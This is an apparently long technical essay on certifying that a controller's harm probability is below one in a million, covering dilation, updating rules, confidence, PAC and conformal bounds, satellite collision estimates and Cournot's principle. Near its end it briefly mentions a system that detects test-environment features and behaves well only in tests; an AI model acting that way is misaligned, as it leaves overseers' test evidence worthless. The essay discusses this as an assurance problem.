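The set protected the agent from a very bad prior, but a moderately bad one would probably have done little damage. In a risky world, the trapped arm yields an average of 9.6 less per pull than the other arm, while in a safe world, the worse arm yields 0.4 less per pull. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm yielded more would therefore avoid that arm if it had more than 4% credence in a risky world.

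When almost all the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent still chose the worse arm on nearly every pull. On the experiment's scale, preventing catastrophes at a rate of 1.5% adds roughly 15 to the reward per run, but the agent's caution lowered it by about 39. The caution would be worthwhile only if a catastrophe were at least two or three times worse than the experiment assumed, or if nobody could be confident that risky worlds were so rare.

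## When new evidence widens the bound

Engineers usually gather evidence to narrow a range of probabilities. With a credal set, a single observation can widen the range whatever it shows, an effect that statisticians call dilation. (Probability dilution in satellite collision estimates, where poorer tracking data lower the calculated probability of a collision, is a different effect.)

Suppose the grid's engineers are sure that harm next year has a probability of one in a million. They have installed an alarm that either sounds or stays silent at the start of the year, each with a probability of 1/2. Nobody knows whether it would sound in every year that brings harm, in none of them, or in some share in between. The probability that the alarm sounds and harm follows is therefore between 0 and one in a million. Dividing by 1/2 gives the probability of harm once the alarm has sounded, which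 is between 0 and 2 in a million. The range is the same if the alarm stays silent.

If the limit is 1.5 in a million, the controller meets it before anyone checks the alarm and exceeds it afterwards, whether or not the alarm went off.

This can't happen with a single prior. For any one distribution p,

p(harm) = p(alarm) p(harm | alarm) + p(silence) p(harm | silence)

so the initial probability is an average of the two later ones and can't be lower than both. Every distribution in the credal set obeys this equation too. One that puts harm at 2 in a million after the alarm has to put it at zero after silence. The upper probability rises in both cases because a different distribution is the worst one each time.

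The size of the effect depends on how often the alarm sounds. If it sounds with probability a, the upper probability becomes 1/a in a million after the alarm and 1/(1 − a) in a million after silence. An alarm that sounds in one year out of 1,000 could raise the upper probability to 1 in 1,000, but silence would raise it only to 1.001 in a million. If the controller's limit is 1.5 in a million, the upper probability exceeds it both after an alarm and after silence only if a is between 1/3 and 2/3.

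### The conditions for dilation

These calculations use the generalised Bayes rule, which updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and then takes the lowest and highest results. Write L for the lower probability and U for the upper. An experiment dilates an event E if, for every possible result H,

L(E | H) < L(E) ≤ U(E) < U(E | H)

*Demystifying Dilation* (Pedersen and Wheeler, 2014) uses an example from Walley to show how new evidence can widen a bound. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. It might always match the first toss or always differ from it. Before we see the second toss, the probability that the first landed heads is exactly 1/2. Once we see the second toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whether the second toss landed heads or tails.

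Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Their conditions depend on how E and H are associated under each distribution, which the following ratio measures:

S = p(E and H) / (p(E) p(H))

The ratio is 1 if E and H are independent, above 1 if each makes the other more likely, and below 1 if each makes the other less likely. Dilation requires that, for every result H, any distribution that gives E its lowest probability after H has a ratio below 1, and any that gives E its highest probability after H has a ratio above 1. Dilation is therefore impossible if E and H are independent under every distribution in the set. If the set is closed and convex, dilation also requires it to contain a distribution under which E and H are independent.

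Those conditions are necessary for dilation but don't guarantee it. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also found that dilation is guaranteed if, for every result, some distribution with the lowest initial probability of E has a ratio below 1 and some distribution with the highest has a ratio above 1. In the alarm example, every distribution gives harm the same initial probability, so dilation occurs as long as the engineers can't rule out an association in either direction.

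Pedersen and Wheeler propose a condition that they describe as necessary and sufficient for dilation. For every result, all distributions that put E's later probability close to its lowest value must have a ratio below 1, and all those that put it close to its highest value must have a ratio above 1. This works when the initial probability is precise, but it isn't sufficient in general. Suppose the alarm again sounds with probability 1/2, and the set contains two distributions and their mixtures. One puts harm at 1 in a million after the alarm and 9 in a million after silence, and the other puts it at 9 and 6 in a million. The condition holds, but the initial range of 5 to 7.5 in a million becomes 6 to 9 after silence. The new range doesn't contain the old one, so this isn't dilation. However, the upper probability rises from 7.5 to 9 in a million after either result, and a certificate with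 an upper limit depends only on the upper probability.

### Where the precise figure came from

In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) describe a clinical trial that randomly assigns one treatment to a patient called Oreta and another to a patient called Tang. Before the assignment, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2. This figure comes from the symmetry of the randomisation and reflects no knowledge about the treatments. Once we learn who received which treatment, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because we don't know which treatment is better.

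The same thing could happen on the grid. Suppose the engineers have two versions of the control software and know that exactly one has a flaw, which causes harm with a probability of 2 in a million per year, but have no idea which one. If they toss a coin to decide which to install, the probability of harm is 1 in a million, and the controller meets a limit of 1.5 in a million. When somebody reads the version number, the range becomes 0 to 2 in a million, and the controller no longer meets the limit.

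Reading the version number doesn't make the grid more dangerous. The one-in-a-million figure was precise only because of the coin toss. Since only one version will run on this grid, the wider range better describes what anyone knows about the risk.

### Paying not to know

For someone with a single prior, free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. If u(a) is the value of taking action a, then

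Σ p(H) maxₐ E(u(a) | H) ≥ maxₐ E(u(a))

where the sum runs over the possible results H. The left-hand side is the value of deciding after seeing the result, and the right-hand side is the value of deciding now. Deciding later is at least as good because one could still take the action that looks best now. According to Pedersen and Wheeler (2015), in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Frank Ramsey had the idea in unpublished work and Leonard Savage proved it, but it became known as Good's principle after I. J. Good defended it in 1967. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with it.

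Suppose harm would cost £10 billion and the engineers can remove the risk for a year with a £12,000 backup. Before they check the alarm, the expected loss from harm is £10,000, so they don't buy the backup. After they check it, the highest expected loss is £20,000 whatever the alarm did. If they follow Γ-maximin, which picks the action whose highest expected loss is lowest, they buy the backup. They can foresee this, so they would pay up to £2,000 to have the alarm disconnected before the year begins. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld discussed such cases in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

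The result depends on the decision rule. Pedersen and Wheeler note that E-admissibility, which keeps every action that is best under some distribution in the set, permits people to refuse free evidence but never requires it. People who then choose among the remaining actions with the least informative distribution always accept free evidence. In the alarm example, that distribution treats the alarm and harm as independent, so the engineers would still do without the backup. Seidenfeld has recommended giving up Γ-maximin rather than dilation. But a regulator who did so could no longer certify systems by their upper probability, because that is a Γ-maximin test.

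A developer who needs a certificate has a reason to avoid new evidence, because the upper probability stays at one in a million if they leave the alarm disconnected or the version number unread. A regulator who sees only the final figures might conclude that the developers who monitor their systems least have the safest ones.

Even an agent with a single prior can have reason to avoid evidence. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument assumes people are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. If they aren't certain, they can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. This could apply to a guardrail that uses a neural network to approximate its posterior, if its developers suspect that the network will handle some new data badly.

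### Does dilation refute imprecise credences?

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that it does. In one version of the problem, someone tosses a fair coin and a mystery coin of unknown bias, and neither toss affects the other. We don't see the results, but a reliable witness tells us that the coins match. The following claims all seem plausible.

- Before the announcement, our credence that the fair coin landed heads should be 1/2.
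- Our credence that the mystery coin landed heads should cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, because we know nothing about its bias.
- Once we know that the coins match, we should have the same credence in heads for both.
- The announcement tells us nothing about the fair coin, so that credence should stay at 1/2.
- The announcement tells us nothing about the mystery coin either, so its range should stay as it was.

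These claims can't all be true. White concludes that we should never have had an imprecise credence about the mystery coin.

James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, argues that the announcement does tell us something about the fair coin. If the mystery coin lands heads with probability β, both coins land heads with probability β/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − β)/2. The coins therefore match half the time, and when they match, the probability that both show heads is β. If we knew that β was 0.9, hearing that the coins match should raise our credence that the fair coin landed heads from 0.5 to 0.9. In Lewis's terms, the announcement is inadmissible evidence, because it gives us information about how the coin landed other than through the coin's chance. Our new credence in heads equals β, so if β could have any value, that credence could too.

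Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum replied to White along similar lines in *Intuitive Dilation?* (2015). They argued that people have poor intuitions about learning that two claims are either both true or both false, whether or not their credences are precise. The case with β at 0.9 supports them, because many people would probably feel, wrongly, that the announcement was irrelevant to the fair coin there too.

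Another objection uses Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which is roughly the rule that people who know what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so defenders of imprecise credences must either give a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept a precise credence in White's case. The grid's engineers face the same problem, because they already know that their range tomorrow will be 0 to 2 in a million.

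The engineers can reply that each distribution in their set satisfies a version of the principle, since the probability it gives today equals the average of the probabilities it might give tomorrow. Only the range as a whole violates it. The engineers know what tomorrow's range will be but not which distributions will be at the top of it. If they adopted that range today, they would lose the information that the two possibilities average out to one in a million.

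Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right. They agree with Joyce that the announcement and the fair coin are dependent, but they also think one can consistently treat the announcement as irrelevant to one's estimate. This is possible with a set of distributions, though not with a single one, because two events can be dependent even when learning about one doesn't change the bounds on the other's probability. Their example is a thick coin that lands on its black side, its white side or its edge with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. When it lands on its edge, someone reports "black" or "white" for unknown reasons. The probability of a "black" report is between 0.3 and 0.7 whatever the report on another toss was, even though the person making the reports may have linked the two.

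They defend a credence of 1/2 after the announcement by imagining a bet. Each time the coins match, we guess how the fair coin landed and win or lose €1. If we toss another fair coin to choose our guess, we break even on average whatever β is. But this supports guessing at random more than it supports a credence of 1/2. Someone whose credence was exactly 1/2 would be just as happy to guess heads every time, and would then lose money on average if β was below 1/2.

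The dispute over the mystery coin matters less for the grid because the alarm is closer to the coin whose second toss may depend on the first, a case in which Pedersen and Wheeler consider dilation reasonable. Under White's approach, the engineers would have to choose a single probability that the alarm sounds in a year with harm, although they have no evidence on which to base it.

### Other ways of updating

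Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2014) considered whether people with imprecise credences could avoid dilation by changing the updating rule or by excluding the credal sets that dilate. Gong and Meng compare the generalised Bayes rule with two other rules. Dempster's rule divides upper probabilities:

U(E | H) = U(E and H) / U(H)

The Geometric rule divides lower ones:

L(E | H) = L(E and H) / L(H)

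Under each rule, the other end of the range for E is 1 minus the result for "not E". Arthur Dempster meant his rule for a narrower class of sets than the engineers have, but neither formula would narrow their range. Every distribution in their set gives the alarm a probability of 1/2, so all three rules give a range of 0 to 2 in a million.

The rules differ when the probability of the evidence is itself imprecise. In a well-known puzzle that Gong and Meng analyse, the authorities have randomly chosen one of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, for parole. A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. If A is to be paroled, the guard could truthfully name either B or C, and we don't know how the guard would choose.

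| Updating rule | Probability of parole for A at first | Probability after the guard names B | Probability after the guard names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule both avoid dilation here, but they contradict each other and both lead to what Gong and Meng call sure loss. Someone who follows Dempster's rule would sell for £2 a ticket that pays £6 if A gets parole, then buy it back for £3 whichever name the guard gave. The Geometric rule would be more dangerous in a certificate, because if parole for A were the harm event, a verifier using the rule would report zero risk after either answer. The generalised Bayes rule at least keeps the original 1/3 within its range.

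*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) looks for updating rules that instead narrow the range for every result. The generalised Bayes rule can't do this when there are finitely many results. The distribution with the highest initial probability of harm must give harm at least that probability after some result, because the initial probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. Other rules can narrow the range every time, but that guarantee should worry a regulator. If every possible result would justify the narrower range, the engineers could have adopted it without running the test.

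Löhr and colleagues instead drop the distributions that fit the data badly. This can't help with the alarm, because every distribution in the set gave it the same probability. A longer record would hardly help either, because an alarm followed by a harm-free year is almost equally likely whether harm comes only after alarms or only in years without an alarm.

Other proposals grade the possibilities instead of dropping any. The conditioning method in *Calculating Uncertainty Intervals From Conditional Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) gives each event a possibility distribution, which rates some probability values as more possible than others. It then converts this into an interval, because users may find the distribution hard to understand. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) assigns imprecise confidences to the probability distributions themselves. Its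 model can still dilate at lower levels, but the highest level implies probabilities that effectively don't. This result depends partly on a conjecture. The engineers would also need some reason to be more confident in one account of the alarm than in another.

According to *Divisive conditioning* (1997), dilation persists in certain robust Bayesian models even as the amount of data grows without limit. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen cite Seidenfeld and colleagues' view that the short run is often of greater interest than the limit, and a certificate for the coming year is about the short run.

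### Learning how the alarm relates to harm

Pedersen and Wheeler distinguish proper dilation from improper dilation. Proper dilation occurs in a model that correctly represents what people know about how two events interact, and they regard it as a warning that an unknown interaction could matter. Improper dilation occurs because the modeller left out some of that knowledge. The engineers can fix it by adding the missing knowledge to the model, and they may need surprisingly little of it.

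Let s be the probability that the alarm sounds in a year with harm. The probability of harm is then 2s in a million after an alarm and 2(1 − s) in a million after silence. If the engineers can show only that s is between 0.25 and 0.75, the range still widens in both cases, but the upper probability is at most 1.5 in a million, so the controller keeps its certificate.

If the engineers can instead show that the alarm is at least as likely to sound in a year with harm as in other years, s is at least 0.5. The range is then 1 to 2 in a million after an alarm and 0 to 1 in a million after silence. The controller therefore fails after an alarm and passes after silence, as one would expect with a useful alarm. The engineers might learn this about the alarm from its design, or by checking whether it tends to sound before minor faults that resemble the start of a harmful blackout.

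It would be a mistake to assume that s is exactly 0.5 just because nobody knows of a connection. That assumption would remove the dilation, but it would also amount to claiming that the alarm and harm are independent. Joyce makes the same objection to treating the announcement and the fair coin as independent.

### Fixing the response in advance

The engineers could also decide how to respond to each result before they see it, and certify the whole policy. If the policy is to run the grid whether or not the alarm sounds, the probability of harm is one in a million under every distribution in the set. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2004) argue that people who use sets of distributions are sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to their prediction, and that doing so avoids dilation.

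Ignoring the alarm seems reasonable as long as nobody knows how it relates to harm. Suppose the grid shut down for the year whenever the alarm sounded. If harm comes only in silent years, this policy leaves the probability of harm at one in a million, so it shuts the grid down half the time without lowering the upper probability. But if the engineers know that s is at least 0.5, the same policy lowers the upper probability to 0.5 in a million.

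This approach also removes the incentive not to monitor. Installing an alarm can't raise the lowest upper probability the developer can achieve, because the developer can always choose a policy that ignores it. If the alarm is informative, a better policy becomes available.

As with infra-Bayesian updating, the drawback is that the resulting figure isn't the probability of harm from now on. The developer also has to plan for results that nobody predicted, perhaps by shutting the grid down whenever one occurs. A certificate for the alarm example could give both figures: "If the grid runs whether or not the alarm sounds, the probability of harm this year is 1 in a million. Once we know whether the alarm has sounded, that probability is between 0 and 2 in a million, because we don't know how the alarm relates to harm."

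## Bayesian bounds compared with confidence and PAC bounds

Engineers who cannot agree on a prior or a credal set may prefer a guarantee that requires neither. Confidence bounds offer one, because the procedure that produces them rarely gives a value below the true harm rate, whatever that rate is. Machine-learning researchers use a similar guarantee, the PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, for systems trained or selected using data. Its error level ε limits how often the system fails on new cases, and δ limits the probability of drawing data so misleading that the system's failure rate exceeds ε.

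| Bound | What is fixed | What is random or uncertain | Meaning at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | The data, the model and the prior | The harm probability θ | Given these data, our credence that θ is below the bound is 95% |
| Confidence | θ | The data, and so the bound | At least 95% of repeated datasets would give a bound no lower than θ |
| PAC | The distribution that cases come from | The data, and so the chosen system | At least 95% of repeated datasets would lead to a system that fails in at most a share ε of new cases |

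The plausible-set guarantee of Bengio and colleagues combines features of confidence and Bayesian bounds. Its δ limits the probability of misleading data, as in a confidence bound, but the guarantee also requires a prior that gives the true theory positive probability.

Suppose 1,000 developers each submit a controller whose harm probability is just above the limit. A regulator who demands 95% confidence will wrongly approve about 50 of them, and the guarantee will still hold. It limits only the share of unsafe controllers that are approved, so every approved controller can be unsafe, as in this case. A credible bound does address the share of approved controllers that are unsafe, but only if the prior matches the controllers that developers submit.

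### A record with no failures

Suppose a controller completes n independent trials without harm. If each trial has harm probability θ, such a record has probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the θ at which this probability falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 20 is about 3, and statisticians know it as the rule of three.

With a flat prior on θ between 0 and 1, the posterior density after n clean trials is (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% credible bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is the formula for the confidence bound with n + 1 in place of n. After 100 clean trials, the confidence bound is 2.95% and the credible bound is 2.92%. If the developers fixed the controller before the trials began, the confidence bound is also a PAC bound.

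The two methods also agree in the case that Dalrymple and colleagues mention, a million miles without intervention. A flat prior gives 63% credence that the failure rate is below one in a million miles, matching the 63% confidence calculated earlier. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles, and a single intervention would have raised it to 4.7.

### Strong priors and many candidates

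The credible and confidence bounds no longer agree once the prior is informative. After a century of harmless operation, the earlier gamma prior with a million imagined harm-free years gives a 95% credible bound of 3 in a million per year, while the 95% confidence bound is 3 in 100 per year.

If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the credible bound would be too low in practically every century of data, because it would take more than 900 harm events to push it that high. A Bayesian can correctly answer that this prior makes a rate of 1 in 1,000 almost impossible, and that the bound is right 95% of the time on average over the rates the prior allows. The confidence bound is ten thousand times higher because it has to work at every rate, including those the engineers have good reason to dismiss.

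Selection also separates the methods. If a controller fails with a probability above ε, it survives n trials with a probability of at most e^(−εn). If developers test N controllers and deploy one with a clean record, the probability that any bad one survives is at most N times as large. Keeping this below δ requires

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε at one in a million and δ at 5%, a single controller needs 3 million clean trials, and the best of 1,000 needs 9.9 million. For a neural network with a million 16-bit weights, N is 2 to the power of 16 million, and the formula gives 11 trillion trials. Fresh trials after training remove the need to correct for N, since the network is fixed by then. A Bayesian makes no explicit correction for N, because the prior must already specify how common bad controllers are among the candidates.

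### False confidence about satellites

Even a flat prior can lead to a strong conclusion when several quantities are unknown. This happened when satellite operators calculated the probability that two objects in orbit would collide. They estimate how far apart the objects will pass and describe the error in that estimate with a normal distribution. The computed collision probability is the part of that distribution inside a small circle whose radius R is the sum of the two objects' radii. Morris, Hejduk and Newman show in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that this probability is a Bayesian posterior from a flat prior over every position in the plane where the objects pass.

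Suppose the tracking errors have standard deviation S in each direction. The computed probability of collision is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, where it equals 1 − e^(−R²/2S²). When S is ten times R, this maximum is 0.5%. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, point out that an analyst with such data will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even when they are about to collide. Tracking errors are usually at least that large. Past a certain point, noisier tracking lowers the computed probability, which operators call probability dilution.

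Noisier radar data can lower the computed probability of a collision, but they don't make a collision itself less likely, because they don't move either satellite. For contrast, Balch and colleagues imagine a tumbling satellite on a collision course, with a thruster that pushes it in a random direction. A stronger push really would make a collision less likely, because it would change the satellite's path.

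Operators can compensate by acting on small probabilities, but only up to a point. For two objects on course for a direct hit, the computed probability is about (R²/2S²)e^(−D²/2S²), where D is the estimated distance. Over repeated sets of tracking data, the exponential factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If operators act whenever the computed probability exceeds T, they will therefore notice the coming collision with a probability of about

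1 − 2TS²/R²

or never, if this is negative. Balch and colleagues took T to be 4.4 in 10,000, the level at which a NASA team treated an encounter as high risk. The team would notice 91% of such collisions when S is ten times R, 65% when it is twenty times R, and none when it is more than about 34 times R. NASA now requires mitigation above 1 in 10,000, which moves that last figure to about 71.

The false confidence theorem generalises the problem to any method that turns data into a probability density over a continuous unknown, provided the density has a finite peak. For any true value, any degree of belief below 1 and any frequency below 1, some false claim will receive at least that degree of belief at least that often. Balch and colleagues prove this by drawing a region around the true value so small that the method nearly always gives it little probability. The claim that the true value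 lies outside the region is false, yet it gets nearly all the probability.

Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that claims with false confidence obviously exist, in a sense, and that this is partly why statisticians haven't taken the theorem very seriously. People are unlikely to ask about a tiny region around a value they don't know, but with satellites that region is where they collide. According to *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), analysts generally don't know which claims are affected.

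Martin gives a partial answer for normally distributed measurements. Claims that the truth lies outside a convex region, such as a circle, suffer from false confidence when the truth is on the region's edge, but claims that divide the possibilities along a straight line do not. "The harm rate is below the limit" is of this second kind when the rate is the only unknown, which may be why the flat prior did so well on the clean record. A grid that becomes unstable only when two poorly measured properties of its power lines both fall within a narrow range would be much more like the satellite case.

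A Bayesian can fairly blame the prior. Morris and colleagues note that a flat prior over an unlimited plane puts infinitely more weight on misses than on collisions, which amounts to being certain beforehand that the objects will miss. They tried to fit a better prior to the Hubble telescope's close approaches, but it fit so poorly that they suspected a mistake in their calculation.

NASA's collision-risk programme has also defended diluted probabilities. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare the two satellites to two cars known only to be somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, although better information might show that they are. Hejduk and colleagues accept that a diluted probability is no evidence of safety. They would still use it like any other probability when deciding whether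 to move a satellite, because manoeuvres carry their own risks and need to be justified. This is reasonable for an operator whose default is not to manoeuvre. It does not carry over to a developer seeking a certificate, because Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is safe.

### What calibration costs

*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) works through a case where two satellites have a combined radius of 2, tracking errors of 2.5 and an estimated distance of 5. The posterior probability of a collision is about 5%. The paper's frequentist method gives 22% confidence in a collision, because satellites exactly 2 apart would appear at least 5 apart in 22% of datasets. When a collision is coming, this method gives more than 95% confidence in a miss in at most 5% of datasets, however noisy the tracking.

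The drawback of a calibrated figure is that it triggers many more warnings. In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) calculated a similar calibrated figure for 76,225 close approaches in NASA's records. They prove that it is never lower than the computed collision probability. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the collision probability flagged 315 approaches and the calibrated figure flagged 11,576. None of the approaches ended in a collision, so the records can't show whether any of the extra warnings would have been useful.

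Morris and colleagues report a preliminary estimate that such a switch would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. Operators would then detect 99.99% of impending collisions between tracked objects. With the present threshold, applied a day ahead, they would detect about 71% for Terra, an Earth-observing satellite, and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. Someone who added up Terra's computed probabilities would have concluded that manoeuvres removed 91% of the risk.

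### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, the published probabilities that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 showed dilution in reverse. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid, which is between 40 and 90 metres wide, on 27 December 2024. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) lists NASA's successive figures as 1.2%, 2.3%, 2.6% and, on 18 February, 3.1%. The last was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The figure fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. On 24 February, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) put it at 1 in 26,000.

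ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this as a familiar pattern. As new observations shrink the region of possible positions, Earth, while inside it, takes up a growing share of the region. Once Earth falls outside, the impact probability drops sharply.

The rise doesn't show that the early figures were wrong. If each night's observations halve the region, Earth has an even chance of staying inside it. The probability then either doubles or drops to zero, so on average it doesn't change. By Ville's inequality, a well-founded probability of 1.2% will reach 3.1% at most 39% of the time, so such rises should happen occasionally. But a low probability based on an uncertain orbit could easily have risen, so it would have been a poor reason to assure people they were safe. We can't tell from one asteroid whether NASA's probabilities are calibrated in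 general.

### Possibility in place of probability

Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, reviews a method that avoids false confidence by giving each claim a lower and an upper probability. For each possible value θ, the method first computes the relative likelihood R(z, θ), which is the probability of the data z under θ divided by the highest probability that any value gives them. It then asks how often data generated under θ would fit θ as badly as the real data do:

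π(θ) = P_θ{R(Z, θ) ≤ R(z, θ)}

The upper probability of a claim is the largest π(θ) among the values of θ that make the claim true. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of the claim's negation. Martin proves that a true claim gets an upper probability of α or less in at most a fraction α of datasets, even if an adversary picks the claim after seeing the data.

After a million clean trials, the upper probability that θ exceeds one in a million is 0.45 and the lower probability is 0, compared with 0.37 under the flat prior. In Cunen and colleagues' satellite example, the upper probability of collision is e^(−(D − R)²/2S²), or 0.49. If the tracking errors were ten times larger, the upper probability would rise to 0.99, making the answer vaguer, while the Bayesian probability would fall from 5% to 0.3%, making it more reassuring.

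The method assumes that the statistical model is right and that nobody knows anything about θ beforehand, but engineers usually know something about it. Validity alone is also easy to achieve, as Martin admits, because a method that always returned "between 0 and 1" would be valid.

### PAC-Bayes and conformal bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds let developers use a prior without having to believe it. Before seeing the data, they choose a distribution P over possible networks. Training gives them another distribution, Q, from which they draw a network at random for each new case. A common version of the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent examples,

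kl(e, E) ≤ [KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

Here e is the average error rate on the examples, and E is the average error rate on new cases from the same distribution. KL is the relative entropy of Q from P, and kl is the relative entropy between two yes-or-no events with probabilities e and E. A badly chosen P loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. This is an advantage over credible bounds, which a bad prior can make badly wrong.

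In an early application, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network on 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Their bound on its error rate was about 16%, while its error rate on test images was about 3%. The relative entropy was roughly 5,100, and at that value a bound of one in a million would require about 5 billion examples without an error. Even if Q equalled P, so that the network had learned nothing, the same bound would require about 12 million.

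Conformal prediction concerns the next case instead of an underlying rate. Suppose the grid's engineers collect n dangerous switching proposals, and a guardrail gives each one a risk score. They set it to block everything that scores at least as high as the lowest of the n. If the next dangerous proposal is exchangeable with these examples, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it scores below all the others and gets through is therefore at most

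1 / (n + 1)

This bound needs no prior and no model of the scores. It equals Walley's upper probability with s = 1. A limit of one in a million requires 999,999 dangerous examples.

The conformal figure is an average over both the possible sets of examples and the next case, so it is a frequentist counterpart of the predictive probability. The engineers have only one set of examples, and the guardrail's miss rate with that set could be higher than the conformal figure. By the rule of three, the miss rate is at most about 3/n for 95% of such sets.

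In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when a robot directed by a language model should ask a person what to do. In one experiment they aimed for a success rate of 85%. By the formula above, as few as six examples could support an error rate of 15%.

### The price of one in a million

Any method that relies only on independent trials, and certifies that a controller's harm probability is at most one in a million if no trial causes harm, needs about 3 million trials to keep its rate of wrongful certification to 5%. With only 1,000 trials, a controller whose harm probability is just above one in a million would have a clean record, and be wrongly certified, 99.9% of the time. A Bayesian can certify after 1,000 clean trials only because the prior gives such controllers a low probability.

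Other assumptions can also lower a bound. Balch and colleagues recommend drawing an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and moving a satellite whenever two ellipsoids overlap. If the ellipsoids extend to four standard deviations, collisions will occur in at most 0.227% of encounters. Extending them to 5.7 standard deviations would lower this bound to below one in a million without more data, but only if tracking errors still follow a normal distribution that far out, and hardly anyone has observed errors that large.

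The guardrail, too, can be tested with fewer examples if all of them are dangerous proposals. If only 1 proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, the guardrail can be allowed to miss 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous ones, and 999 examples are enough. But collecting that many would take about a million ordinary proposals. The engineers could write the examples themselves, but they would then have to assume that these resemble the dangerous proposals the controller will make.

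The trials must also represent the cases the system will meet in use. Confidence bounds need the harm probability to stay the same, PAC and PAC-Bayes bounds need future cases to come from the same distribution as the data, and conformal bounds need the next case to be exchangeable with the earlier ones. If the distributions of test cases and real cases are a total variation distance d apart, the probability of harm can be up to d higher in real use than in the tests, so even a shift of one in a million could use up the whole allowance. A Bayesian model can allow for changing conditions, provided it describes the change correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a system detects features unique to the test environment and behaves well only there. Clean trials, however many, would then be almost no evidence of how it behaves on a real grid.

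## What evidence could refute a claim of tiny probability

No finite record is logically inconsistent with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If a blackout injured somebody next year, the grid's certificate could still be correct, because a nonzero probability below one in a million still allows harm. A thousand harm-free years would not prove the certificate either, because a much more dangerous grid could also go that long without harming anyone.

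Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so it was a serious problem for his account of science that people could use chance to explain anything. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he pointed out that they could even describe gravity as a long coincidence among randomly moving particles, if they assumed that the universe had lasted long enough. Yet physicists do reject probability claims in practice. Popper therefore proposed a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. Under this rule, we should stop calling a coin fair if it lands heads far too often whenever anyone tosses it a thousand times.

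This rule doesn't help much with a catastrophe that happens once. Popper thought a physicist who saw an extremely improbable event, and couldn't reproduce it, could never decide what had really happened. A single blackout isn't a reproducible effect, so by Popper's rule it would not refute the certificate, though repeated blackouts on similar grids could.

### Cournot's principle

An older rule does apply to single events. Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, is that an event with a very small probability will not happen if it is singled out in advance. Cournot's example was a heavy cone balancing on its tip, which he considered mathematically possible but physically impossible. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) recounts how several leading French and Russian mathematicians later built their understanding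 of probability on this principle. Paul Lévy regarded it as the only connection between probability theory and reality.

In 1939, Émile Borel proposed that a probability is negligible at 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. The grid's limit happens to equal his human threshold. On Borel's view, the certificate amounts to a prediction that the grid will cause no harm next year, and a harmful blackout would refute it.

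Cournot's principle gives a clear test that works for a system deployed once, but the test is crude. Certificates for one in a million and one in a billion amount to the same prediction, that the harm won't happen, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

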